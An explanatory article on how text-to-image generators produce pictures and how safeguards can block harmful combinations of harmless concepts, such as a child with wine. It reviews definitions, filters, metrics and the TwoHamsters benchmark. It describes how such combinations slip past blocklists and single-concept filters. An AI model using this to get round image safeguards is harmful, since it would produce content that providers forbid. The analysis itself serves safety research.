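# Defences Against Harmful Combinations of Harmless Concepts in Text-to-Image Models

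## How an image generator reads a prompt and where it can be checked

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 are well-known models that anyone can download, and chat products such as ChatGPT also include image generators. The companies behind these systems forbid some kinds of picture, and many of their safeguards search for a single forbidden thing, such as a banned word in the request or nudity in the result. Those safeguards have trouble when the harm comes from a combination. A child and a glass of wine are each acceptable subjects, but a picture of the child drinking the wine shows underage drinking. Compositional harm is harmful meaning that arises from combining concepts that are each acceptable alone. A concept here is any object, attribute, action or style that a model can draw and a prompt can name. Zhang, Liang and colleagues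 (2026) call this harm Multi-Concept Compositional Unsafety (MCCU) in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*.

Researchers have tried to stop such pictures at several points between the prompt and the finished image. The information available to a defence differs a lot from one point to the next, so this section follows one harmless prompt, "a child at a table with a glass of juice", through the whole process.

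### From words to embeddings

An early version of Stable Diffusion first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. The list and the network that processes these numbers come from CLIP, a pair of networks that Radford, Kim and colleagues trained to match pictures with captions in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP's list has 49,152 entries and does not distinguish capital from small letters. The versions of CLIP used in image generators take 77 tokens at a time.

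The text encoder, a neural network, then turns the token numbers into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a picture as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Each token gets its own embedding, which also includes information from the tokens before it, so the embedding for "juice" contains some information about "child" and "table". CLIP uses the embedding of the end marker, which comes after all the words, as a summary of the whole prompt. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains that Stable Diffusion uses the embeddings of all the tokens.

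Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures. For each batch of N pairs, they adjusted the two networks to raise the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and is 1 when they point the same way. Distance in this space therefore reflects how well a caption matches a picture. The training objective had no label for whether a scene was acceptable, so a defence that looks for harm in these embeddings relies on something CLIP was not directly trained to represent.

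Newer generators often add a second kind of encoder. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, run the prompt through two CLIP encoders and also through T5, a Google language model. This produces a sequence of 154 embeddings with 4,096 numbers each. According to *oboro* (2025), CLIP supplies the concepts and the style, while T5 supplies syntax, spatial relations and spelling. That division is probably too neat, but relations do matter in our prompt, because the words "child", "table" and "glass" do not settle who has the glass. A generator that handles relations well will put it in front of the child.

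### From noise to picture

The picture begins as random noise. Early diffusion models removed the noise from the pixels directly, which was slow and took a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, instead removed it from a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. An encoder compresses pictures into latents, and a matching decoder turns latents back into pictures. With a compression factor of 8 along each side, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each holding a few numbers.

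To train the generator, researchers take the latent of a captioned picture, add noise ε to it, and have a network predict that noise from the noisy latent z, the step number t and the caption's embedding c. The training error is the squared difference between the added and predicted noise, ‖ε − ε(z, t, c)‖². To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes part of the noise at each step, using the network's estimate. Rombach and colleagues used 250 steps in their main text-to-image test. At some point during these steps, the latent begins to represent a child, a table and a glass.

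The prompt enters at every step, through layers that perform cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the half-finished picture, one for each location. The keys K and values V come from the token embeddings, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores every location against every token. The softmax turns those scores into weights that add up to 1, and each location receives a weighted mixture of the values. Where the glass is forming, "glass" and "juice" should get large weights. Stable Diffusion does this on grids of 64, 32, 16 and 8 cells a side, according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023).

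*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) plots the attention weights in Google's Imagen model as a map for each word. Such maps may not reveal compositional harm. Zhang and colleagues inspected the attention of FLUX.1 on harmful combinations and found that the maps mainly correspond to the individual concepts, with no clear map for the relation between them. They illustrate this with examples rather than a measurement, so the evidence is only suggestive.

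Left to itself, this procedure follows the prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step the network makes two predictions for the same latent, and the software combines them (the step number is left out here):

guided noise = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

The term ε(z, c) is the prediction with the prompt, ε(z) is the prediction with an empty prompt, and w sets the strength of the guidance. The same formula can be written as ε(z, c) + w · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and w exaggerates it. When w is zero, there is no guidance. Developers must hide the caption at random during training so that the network can handle an empty prompt. Esser and colleagues blank each of their three encoders independently 46.4% of the time, so all three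 are blank together in about 10% of training steps.

Guidance reduces variety, because the pictures cluster around the most typical reading of the prompt, but it greatly improves quality. Defenders can also use it by replacing the empty prompt with text that names something unwanted (a "negative prompt"). The same subtraction then pushes each step away from the unwanted thing.

After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass, and the child with the juice appears.

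### What newer generators changed

Early Stable Diffusion uses a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture grid and then enlarges it again. Its cross-attention layers feed information from the text embeddings into the picture, but the embeddings themselves stay fixed. Esser and colleagues replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. In their design, text tokens and picture patches have separate weights but share one attention operation, so information flows both ways and the representation of the prompt changes as the picture develops. FLUX.1 mixes blocks of this type with blocks that process text and picture in a single stream, as *Pareto-Enhanced Portrait Generation* (2026) explains.

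Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also changed how noise becomes a picture, by using flow matching. In the straight-line version that Esser and colleagues adopt, the noisy latent at time t is (1 − t) times the clean latent plus t times the noise, and the network predicts the direction of travel along that line. A straight path needs fewer steps and accumulates less error.

Some generators have dropped CLIP and T5. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator that takes its embeddings from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles both language and pictures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as a native part of the chat model. These differences limit which defences work on which generator. A method that edits the cross-attention layers of a U-Net has no such layers to edit in Stable Diffusion 3, and a classifier trained on CLIP embeddings cannot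 simply take embeddings from Qwen2.5-VL.

Commercial services also use other software alongside the generator. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the model from the full system, which can include text filters, image checks and a module that enhances the prompt. A chat product may expand our nine or ten words into a paragraph about a sunny kitchen and a wooden table before sending it to the generator. The rewritten prompt can contain details that the user never typed, so checking it can give a different result from checking the user's words.

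### Where a defence can act

There are six places along this route where a defender can step in.

| Place | What the defence has to work with | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The user's words or the rewritten prompt | Refuse the request, or rewrite it |
| Embedding | The text encoder's numbers | Classify them, or shift them away from a harmful meaning |
| Model weights | The model itself, before any request arrives | Remove the ability to draw a concept, or to draw certain concepts together |
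| Half-finished latent | A partly formed picture and its attention maps | Stop the generation early, or steer it |
| Finished picture | The pixels | Withhold the picture |
| Prompt and picture together | The request and its result | Judge whether the result breaks a policy in context |

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) surveys methods for concept erasure, which means changing a model's weights or internal computation so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. The survey sorts these methods by whether they intervene in the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the U-Net, but changing the text encoder's weights also changes every embedding it produces.

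Which defences are practical depends largely on access to the model. A company that only rents a generator through an interface can check the prompt and the picture, but it cannot change the embedding, the weights or the latent. Anyone who runs a downloadable model can leave out a separate filter, while a change to the weights is at least part of the downloaded file. Timing also matters, because refusing a prompt takes almost no computing, while a check on the finished picture comes after all the computing is done.

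Large providers combine checks at several of these places. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes policy checks by a language model before the request reaches the generator, followed by a "safety reasoning model" that examines both the generator's inputs and the finished picture. The card for the earlier ChatGPT Images 2.0 has "safety classifiers" at the first stage instead. The newer card adds that the monitor's training covers the intent of a prompt as well as the content policies. This is a move towards judging the request as a whole, but a description of the layers doesn't show how well they work.

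The simplest defence is a blocklist, and its limits show why that move is needed. The software rejects any prompt that contains a string on the list. This check runs on the raw text, before any encoder has related one word to another. Our juice prompt passes, as it should. If the juice becomes wine, the prompt still passes, because neither "child" nor "wine" can go on the list without blocking many innocent requests. Forbidding the two words as a pair would reject a family dinner where the adults have wine and the child has juice, and it would miss any description of the harmful scene in other words. A list of pairs would also be unmanageable, because 10,000 everyday words make about 50 million pairs, and somebody would have to decide which of them are harmful, and in which arrangement.

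### How studies measure success

Most studies of filters report the same few numbers. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts or pictures that the filter blocks.

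Precision and F1 depend heavily on the mix of items in the test. Zhang and colleagues tested filters on a set with roughly ten harmful items for every harmless one, and they warn that this inflates precision. It also inflates F1. A filter that flagged everything in such a set would have a precision of about 91%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 95%. The best defence in their test, a prompt filter combined with an image filter, had an F1 of 94.4%. Its recall, precision and accuracy together imply that it flagged about 35% of the harmless items, which is too high a false alarm rate for most services.

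Attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain a forbidden picture that succeed. Some papers count any request that gets past the filter as a success, while others require the picture to show the harm. For combinations, the second standard is much stricter because the generator must also draw every part. Zhang and colleagues measure the drawing and the harm separately.

Two further numbers measure whether a defence has damaged the generator. The first, the CLIP score, is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of a picture and its prompt, sometimes multiplied by a constant. A higher score means a closer match, but the score is a coarse measure of whether a picture combines the concepts in its prompt. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1 had similar scores, 0.254 and 0.274, but on prompts for harmful combinations FLUX.1 drew both concepts 99%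 of the time and Stable Diffusion 1.5 only 48%.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of pictures. A network converts every picture into a list of features, and the measure treats each collection as a bell-shaped cloud with mean μ and covariance Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID means the two sets of images are more alike. When Rombach and colleagues added guidance to their text-to-image model, its FID against real photographs fell from 23.31 to 12.63. Zhang and colleagues instead compare a model's pictures before and after concept erasure, so a low FID means the erasure changed the pictures little. FID is named after the Inception network, but Esser and colleagues compute it with CLIP features. FID values from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. Because FID describes whole collections, a model can also have an excellent score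 and still generate the child with the wine.

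## What makes harm compositional

A picture of a child drinking wine is a clear example of compositional harm, but anyone building a defence also needs to know where the category ends, so they can decide which pictures to block. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions, which give different results for some quite ordinary pictures.

### The formal definitions

Zhang and colleagues begin with a safety test, F. For any content x, F(x) is true if x is acceptable under a chosen policy. Two concepts v₁ and v₂ form a harmful pair when

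F(v₁) ∧ F(v₂) ∧ ¬F(v₁ ⊕ v₂)

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", so each concept passes the test alone but the two together fail it. The symbol ⊕ stands for composition, by which the researchers mean that the concepts interact in one scene. They present the formula as a working rule for choosing test examples, not as a description of what happens inside a generator.

An earlier definition comes from Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. They write a combination m as a conjunction of concepts:

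m = c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₖ

The COGFD paper gives each picture a theme, a category label such as "underage drinking". Different combinations can express the same theme. "Kids drink wine" and "boys drink beer" share only the word "drink", yet both show underage drinking. The task is to change the model's weights so that it becomes much less likely to draw the theme and stays nearly as good at drawing everything else. COGFD, the paper's method for doing this, uses a language model to list combinations that share a theme.

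The choice of definition affects how much a defender has to find. Zhang and colleagues' formula treats each pair as a separate item, so a defender who has dealt with "child" and "wine" must still deal with "boy" and "beer". Nie and colleagues target the whole theme, which is closer to what a policy forbids. Covering a whole theme is also harder because, as they point out, there is no well-established list of high-risk combinations.

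Nie and colleagues don't mention safety in their definition. The task is the same for a harmless theme, and in one demonstration they erase the combination of a cat and a sketch style. They account for the harmlessness of the parts only indirectly, by requiring that the model can still draw other themes. Zhang and colleagues make the harmlessness of the parts an explicit condition, but their formula is usable only if someone can evaluate F.

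Both formulas leave out who is doing what. A conjunction is true whenever all its parts are present. The family dinner that a blocklist would wrongly reject contains a child, drinking and wine, so the conjunction holds even though the harmful theme is absent. Similarly, the same two concepts can produce a harmful picture or a harmless one, so F(v₁ ⊕ v₂) has no definite value without a specific picture.

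Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Concepts to Interactions*, avoid this by defining harm through the relation between the concepts. They let r stand for a harmful interaction, and measure how often it appears in pictures x that a model generates from a prompt p:

P(r | p) = E[ 1{x ⊨ r} ]

The term 1{x ⊨ r} equals 1 if the picture shows the interaction and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the pictures the model generates for that prompt. In the paper's example, a chef cutting vegetables and a person attacking somebody both involve a person and a knife, but only the attack contains r. The paper shows that older erasure methods, which suppress the knife everywhere, can leave the chef cutting vegetables with bare hands. The definition also handles the family dinner. However, it does not require the parts to be harmless, so it also covers a plain request for violence. Someone also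 still has to decide which interactions count as harmful.

The same applies to combinations of more than two concepts. Nie and colleagues allow any number, and Zhang and colleagues describe cases with three or four, including a set of household objects that together suggest drug preparation. A sensible rule would count a combination only if removing any one part makes the rest acceptable. Otherwise, if "child" and "wine" are a harmful pair, then "child", "wine" and "tree" would also count, although "tree" contributes nothing to the harm.

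### Neighbouring kinds of harm

A text filter can search for an explicit phrase such as "underage drinking", but a prompt for a child, a table and a glass of wine contains no phrase that names the harm. The two prompts may produce identical pictures, so the difference between them matters for checks on the prompt but not for checks on the image.

Some prompts contain no banned word but still tend to produce banned content. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EIUP*, call these implicit unsafe prompts. One of their milder examples is "a painting of starry night", which often produces a picture in Van Gogh's style without naming him. Their defence names the unwanted concept in a second prompt, uses the attention maps to find the matching part of the half-finished picture, and weakens it. This depends on the picture containing a single thing that a defender can look for, such as Van Gogh's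 style. With underage drinking, the maps would lead to a child or a glass, and neither is the problem by itself.

Descriptions of a banned thing are harder to classify. Nie and colleagues note that a model that has unlearned "Superman" might still draw a similar figure from "male", "blue tights" and "red cape". If a policy forbids the character, this case fits the formula of Zhang and colleagues, since every part is safe and the whole is not. It still seems better to treat it as a look-alike, because the picture contains one recognisable forbidden figure that an image filter could be trained to detect. The boundary is not sharp. A syringe beside white powder suggests drug use partly because of the combination and partly because the viewer assumes the powder is a drug, when it might be flour.

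Words inside a picture can also change its meaning. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their problem from this one, because in theirs the harm comes only from the things the picture shows. They add that poor lettering naturally limits harm from written text. That limit is probably weaker now. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 recent generators for pictures such as diagrams, screens and official records. Nine of the generators scored above 4 out of 5 for following the request, although the score covers more than lettering.

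Finally, the parts can be separate inputs rather than concepts in one scene. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) study sets of individually acceptable pictures that are harmful only together. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) applies the same idea to questions about images, and keeps a question only if it looks entirely ordinary without the image. Both cases fit the formula of Zhang and colleagues, but a guard for them has to compare several inputs. A request to merge two innocent photographs differs from both because it produces one picture, whose harm is compositional in the usual sense.

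### Why adding up separate scores fails

A filter cannot, in general, identify harmful prompts by giving each concept its own risk score, adding up the scores of the concepts in a prompt, and blocking the prompt if the total is above a threshold. An example with four concepts is enough to prove this. The verdicts in the example below are illustrative and were chosen to make the argument easy to follow.

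| | Driving | School |
|---|---|---|
| **Wine** | Harmful: drink-driving | Harmless: a tasting class for adults |
| **Rifle** | Harmless: a hunter's car | Harmful: a weapon in a school |

Let w, r, d and s be the scores for wine, rifle, driving and school, and let T be the threshold. If the filter blocks both harmful pairs, then

w + d > T and r + s > T, so w + d + r + s > 2T

If it also lets both harmless pairs through, then

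w + s ≤ T and r + d ≤ T, so w + s + r + d ≤ 2T

The two totals are sums of the same four numbers, so they are equal, and one cannot be above 2T while the other is not. Therefore, no choice of scores and threshold gets all four cases right. For example, if w = 3, r = 4, d = 2 and s = 1, each harmful pair scores 5, the tasting class scores 4 and the hunter's car scores 6. Any threshold low enough to block the harmful pairs also blocks the hunter's car.

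Turning the total into a probability does not help if a higher total always means a higher probability, because the filter still ranks the prompts in the same order. Multiplying positive scores also fails, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Using the highest single score is worse, because the filter then misses every compositional harm in which each concept scores below the threshold alone.

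Adding concept scores can catch one isolated harmful pair. Suppose "child" and "wine" score 5 each, all other concepts score 1, and the threshold is 8. Among prompts with two concepts, only "child" with "wine" exceeds the threshold. Adding scores can fail when concepts from one harmful pair form harmless pairs with concepts from another, as they do in the table. Such cases will be common for a filter that must cover many subjects.

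Adding a score for each pair of concepts would mean scoring the same 50 million pairs that made a blocklist unmanageable. Even a complete set of pair scores could not distinguish a harmful version of the family dinner from a harmless one, because the list of concepts is the same whoever holds the wine.

The proof applies only to scores that are fixed for each concept separately. It does not rule out a classifier that works on the embedding of the whole prompt, because a text encoder mixes information between words before the classifier receives the embedding. Experiments are needed to show how well such a classifier recognises harmful combinations.

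### Hard cases

Zhang and colleagues classify a syringe and white powder as substance abuse because the pair strongly suggests injected drugs. If the same objects were on a pharmacist's bench, next to scales and labelled jars, most viewers would see somebody preparing medicine. A defender therefore cannot assume that a scene is harmful just because it contains a harmful pair. A formula with two concepts cannot represent the pharmacy setting, whereas Gong and colleagues could define the harmful interaction as somebody preparing an illegal drug.

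Automatic checks have difficulty with settings of this kind. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of unsafe terms from those of ordinary harmless terms. It flagged 94.5% of unsafe terms it had not seen before and only 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms, but it flagged 27.0% of harmless terms close to a dangerous subject, such as medical emergencies, combat sports and historical conflicts. These were single terms rather than combinations, so the result does not directly measure how a filter would treat the pharmacy. It suggests, however, that a medical setting may make a filter more likely to flag a prompt when it should make it less likely. Filters may also miss gory pictures, because, as Lv and colleagues explain, the red liquids or anatomical materials in them may look like food, art or medicine.

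A health campaign against underage drinking is a harder case. Its poster might show the forbidden scene, a child with a glass of wine, above a warning to parents. The definition by Nie and colleagues would count the poster as part of the theme, so successfully removing the theme from a model would also stop it from generating the poster. Under the formula of Zhang and colleagues, whether the poster counts as harmful depends on the policy behind F, which could make an exception for health education. Zhu and colleagues build this kind of exception into their image checker, which clears an image if something visible in it neutralises the harm. The warning would probably qualify, but someone could crop it out and leave an ordinary picture of a child drinking wine.

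A friendly-looking poster can also be harmful. Zhu and colleagues describe a cartoon that gives unsafe medication advice in a style that appeals to children, though nothing in it looks shocking.

Other cases depend on place and time. A nineteen-year-old with a glass of wine is below the legal drinking age in the United States but above it in most of Europe, and a picture rarely shows anyone's exact age. Two of the ten themes that Nie and colleagues test concern Muslims with pork or with alcohol. Some viewers would find such a picture insulting to Islam, while others would see an ordinary meal. Laws and customs can support a policy for one country, but they vary too much for a single worldwide list of harmful combinations to be easy to defend.

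Zhang and colleagues asked language models to take on different personas when suggesting pairs, because the risks vary with region, culture and belief. A committee then chose from the suggestions. Of their 51 pairs, 14 fall under hate speech and discrimination, the largest of their six categories. Many of these rely on a stereotype or a religious rule that the viewer has to know already. The researchers warn that a new meme or a change in social context can make a previously safe combination harmful. At least one of their pairs appears to draw on rumours about the origin of Covid-19, and few people would have understood it as an insult in 2018. A fixed list will therefore go out of date even if it was complete when written.

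### Is each part safe alone?

The formula by Zhang and colleagues assumes that each concept is safe or unsafe on its own. Gong and colleagues reject that assumption. In their view, a knife is neither safe nor unsafe until we know what somebody is doing with it. "Safe alone" can reasonably be read to mean only that a typical picture of the concept is acceptable, which researchers can check by generating pictures of one concept at a time. But a concept's status then depends on what is typical, and a typical picture of a rifle is closer to being unacceptable than a typical picture of a chair.

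Whether a part counts as harmless also depends on the policy. The pairs in the test by Zhang and colleagues include cannabis leaves and cigarettes, which a strict service for children might forbid outright. On that service, pairs with these concepts would not count as compositional harm, because one part is already forbidden. This matters little in practice, since a filter for single concepts could block them. But the same failure can be compositional on one service and not on another, and a result measured under one policy may not carry over to another.

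Whether something counts as a concept or a combination depends partly on the choice of vocabulary. "Drink-driving" is a familiar phrase, so a defender could put it on a blocklist as a single action, making it an ordinary banned concept. Splitting it into "driving" and "wine" makes it a combination again, although the picture has not changed. Nie and colleagues count objects, attributes and styles as concepts, which narrows the choice but does not settle it.

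For a defender, whether a harm is compositional depends on what the system can recognise. Drink-driving is compositional for a filter that recognises only cars, drivers and bottles, but not for one that has learned to identify drink-driving as a whole. Defining the category relative to a defence suits its purpose, which is to explain why some defences fail.

### Is the harm in the picture?

The definitions also assume that someone can judge a picture by looking at it. One objection is that the meaning depends on the viewer, because someone who doesn't know a stereotype will see nothing wrong in a picture that repeats it. Zhang and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe the harm as "perceivable by specific groups" and record a target group for each example. They can still reply that an insult remains an insult when one listener does not know the language. A policy can be based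 on whether enough people will understand the harmful meaning, without considering every viewer.

Zhu and colleagues define functional visual harm as the risk that comes from what a picture enables, rather than only from what it depicts. A forged record may look entirely ordinary because that is how it deceives, so judging it by what it depicts, as one would judge a picture of underage drinking, overlooks its purpose. In their test of 669 requests for pictures with a harmful function, the 11 generators refused only 2.45% on average.

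They also tested image checkers on 500 harmful images and 200 harmless ones of the same types. Existing safety detectors that were given only the image caught at most 44% of the harmful ones. A checker that used the language model GPT-5.4 to assess the content, the harm and how the image supported that harm separately caught 90.8% and flagged none of the harmless ones. This checker wasn't given the request either, so in most cases the image itself contained visible signs of its intended use.

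The answer is only partial, because the harmless images were different pictures. A checker that sees only the image cannot distinguish between two uses of the same picture, such as a photograph of a child with wine shown in a medical lecture and in an advertisement. A provider usually has the request and the result, but cannot know where the picture will be used. That is a good practical reason to judge the picture, but it doesn't show that all the harm is in the picture.

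How far do people agree when they make these judgements? Three annotators checked the candidate images for Zhang and colleagues, and their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.73. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

AC1 = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the share of judgements on which two annotators agree, averaged over the pairs of annotators, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. For yes-or-no questions, pₑ is at most 0.5, so a value of 0.73 means that two annotators agreed on between 73% and 87% of the judgements. The researchers call this substantial agreement, which seems fair, but the annotators still disagreed on at least one judgement in eight.

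The agreement figure probably makes the definition look more reliable than it is. The annotators had written the paper and already shared an idea of what to look for, and automatic screening had removed most of the candidates before they began. They also judged whether each picture showed the right concepts, which is easier than judging whether it was harmful. Viewers outside the team, in countries with different customs, might well agree less, particularly about pairs that depend on religion or stereotype.

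## Measuring whether a generator avoids harmful combinations

An old image generator asked for a child drinking wine may draw the child and leave out the wine. The picture is harmless only because the generator failed to follow the prompt, so a useful test has to separate this failure from real safety. Zhang and colleagues built a test set for this purpose and called it TwoHamsters, because hamsters are solitary animals that fight to the death when two are housed together.

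### Building TwoHamsters

The set is based on 51 concept pairs that experts chose from a language model's suggestions. The model's personas combined an occupation, a faith, a race, an age and a gender, and the researchers' lists allow 432 combinations (4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). The lists have some gaps. For example, the four faiths do not include Hinduism, although one of the final pairs relies on a Hindu custom. The categories for the pairs also changed between versions of the paper. The first version used ten and filed a child with a wine bottle under hate, while the later version uses six and puts that pair under regulated goods and restricted activities.

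Next, the language model Qwen-Flash wrote prompts in sets of three, one for the combination and one for each concept alone. A single-concept prompt could not mention or imply the other concept. For the combination, the researchers told Qwen-Flash to express the harm through how the two concepts interact, rather than just list them. The combination prompts are therefore deliberately harmful, even though they avoid naming the harm, so they cannot show how often an innocent request for the same two concepts accidentally produces a harmful image.

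This produced about 100,000 candidate prompts, which the researchers reduced in two automatic steps. They first removed near-duplicates by comparing CLIP embeddings. Whenever two prompts for the same pair had a cosine similarity above 0.95, they dropped the more typical one. They then had FLUX.1 draw the remaining prompts, and used CLIP to check that the concepts appeared. The first version of the paper gives the rule for keeping a prompt:

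sim(I_AB, v_A) ≥ γ_A and sim(I_AB, v_B) ≥ γ_B

I_AB is the picture of the combination, v_A and v_B are the two concepts, and sim is cosine similarity. The threshold γ_A is the lowest score among the accepted pictures of concept A alone, and γ_B is the same for concept B. So the wine in the combined picture must be at least as recognisable as in the lowest-scoring accepted picture of wine alone.

Finally, the team's three annotators checked the pictures, leaving 5,851 prompts for harmful combinations. Adding the single-concept prompts and some prompts for safe combinations brings the whole set to about 20,000.

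### Three rates and how they fit together

Suppose a model draws one picture for each of N harmful-combination prompts. For picture i, let aᵢ be 1 if both concepts appear and 0 otherwise, and let uᵢ be 1 if the picture carries a harmful meaning and 0 otherwise. The three main measures are then

UAR = (1/N) Σ aᵢ

MDR = 1 − (1/N) Σ aᵢuᵢ

CMDR = 1 − (Σ aᵢuᵢ) / (Σ aᵢ)

The rendering rate (UAR) is the share of prompts for which the model draws both concepts. The defence rate (MDR) is the share of prompts that do not yield a picture with both concepts and the harmful meaning. The conditional defence rate (CMDR) is the same share, counted only over pictures that show both concepts. The three are linked by

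1 − MDR = UAR × (1 − CMDR)

The left side is the share of prompts that produce the harmful picture. For FLUX.1, the right side is 0.9935 × 0.9907 = 0.9843, so 98.43% of the prompts produce it and the MDR is 1.57%. The table below converts the published percentages for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 into approximate numbers of prompts.

| | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-combination prompts | 5,851 | 5,851 |
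| Both concepts drawn | 5,813 (UAR 99.35%) | 2,843 (UAR 48.59%) |
| Both drawn, no harmful meaning | 54 | 417 |
| Both drawn, harmful meaning | 5,759 | 2,426 |
| MDR | 1.57% | 58.54% |
| CMDR | 0.93% | 14.67% |

The older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, looks far safer by MDR mainly because it often fails to draw both concepts. Of the 3,425 prompts that count as defended, about 3,008 (88%) are cases in which it did not draw both. When it did, the result was harmful 85% of the time.

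CMDR excludes cases where the model failed to draw the concepts, so each model is scored on a different set of prompts. The prompts that Stable Diffusion 1.4 can draw may be unusually simple. A picture can also be harmless because the model drew both concepts but got the relation between them wrong, for example by placing the wine on a shelf behind the child. Such pictures would raise the CMDR without showing that the model recognised the harm.

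The right measure also depends on the defence. Combination erasure aims for a low UAR, which would be a weakness in an ordinary model. If erasure worked perfectly, the model would never generate the two concepts together, so its MDR would be 100% and its CMDR would be undefined because there would be no pictures to count.

A model that produced only grey noise would also have an MDR of 100%, so the defence rates need other measures beside them. SCR measures whether a model still draws the parts of a pair when a prompt asks for one of them alone. SAR is the equivalent of UAR for safe combinations, and for FLUX.1 it is 99.40%. A defence that stopped a model from ever drawing a child and a glass together could still have a good SCR, so a measure like SAR is needed to detect the problem. NCR covers concepts outside the pair, which matters mostly after erasure, because erasure can damage those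 concepts too.

### Ten models and one claim

The later version of the paper covers 13 generators, ten of which work from text alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their results that models which follow instructions better are more exposed to compositional harm. The first version reports MDR and SCR side by side for all ten text-only models:

| Model | MDR (%), first version | SCR (%), first version |
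|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 41.00 | 89.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 40.91 | 89.21 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 29.54 | 93.36 |
| Janus-Pro | 19.01 | 90.90 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 16.64 | 95.86 |
| PixArt-α | 11.34 | 98.14 |
| Playground 2.5 | 10.29 | 97.10 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 3.45 | 98.05 |
| CogView4 | 3.28 | 98.38 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.48 | 99.56 |

These figures should not be mixed with those of the later version, which reports 58.54% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.57% for FLUX.1. The prompts are unlikely to explain the change, because the first version has 17,547 of them, which in sets of three makes 5,849 harmful combinations, only two fewer than in the later version. In the first version, 59.09% of the prompts succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the later one, the model draws both concepts for only 48.59% of the prompts, so fewer than half could succeed. Either the researchers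 made their check for the concepts stricter, or they generated new pictures that turned out quite differently.

Within the first version, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.94, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Leaving out FLUX.1 only changes it to −0.92. Age alone doesn't explain this pattern, because Janus-Pro is newer than Stable Diffusion XL but draws single concepts less reliably and has a higher MDR. Skill with single concepts doesn't fully explain it either, because PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have almost the same SCR but MDRs of 11.34% and 3.45%. They may differ in how well they combine concepts, which SCR does not measure.

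Much of this pattern follows from how MDR is calculated. If a model has no tendency to avoid harm, its CMDR is close to zero and its MDR is roughly 1 − UAR, so any improvement in drawing both concepts lowers the MDR by the same amount. In the later version, if Stable Diffusion 1.4 kept its own CMDR but drew both concepts as often as FLUX.1, its MDR would fall from 58.54% to about 15%. Drawing would then account for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the two models. Changing the CMDR first and the UAR second raises that share to nearly nine-tenths.

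The low CMDRs are more informative. The three measures are related in a way that means a model's CMDR can never exceed its MDR. If the first version's MDR follows the same definition, then Stable Diffusion 3.5 and CogView4 avoided the harmful meaning in at most about 3.5% of the pictures that showed both concepts. Models that drew better showed no visible ability to recognise and avoid the combination.

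The researchers go further in the first version and argue that training for strict adherence to prompts effectively bypasses safety constraints. The comparison can't establish that, because the ten models differ in size, training data and text encoders, and nothing in the results indicates that any of them ever had a constraint against these combinations. A proper test would compare one model before and after extra training on following instructions.

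The first version also claims that safety training concentrates on explicit hazards and neglects those that require social understanding, but this fits the data less well. The researchers based the claim on an average MDR of about 9% for harassment and 22% for sexual content. But the highest average, about 24%, is for humiliation, which consists largely of insults to religious and cultural symbols. Those pictures require as much social knowledge as any in the set. A simpler explanation is that older models had trouble drawing some of the pairs.

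### Prompts chosen with FLUX.1

FLUX.1's extreme scores are partly due to how the researchers selected the prompts. They kept a prompt only if FLUX.1 had drawn its target concepts, and annotators then checked FLUX.1's pictures for the intended harm. If FLUX.1 had drawn both concepts for only 70% of the original candidates, the screening would have discarded the other 30%, and FLUX.1's UAR on the remaining prompts would still have been close to 100%. The human check affects its CMDR similarly, because prompts whose FLUX.1 picture looked harmless were supposed to be removed.

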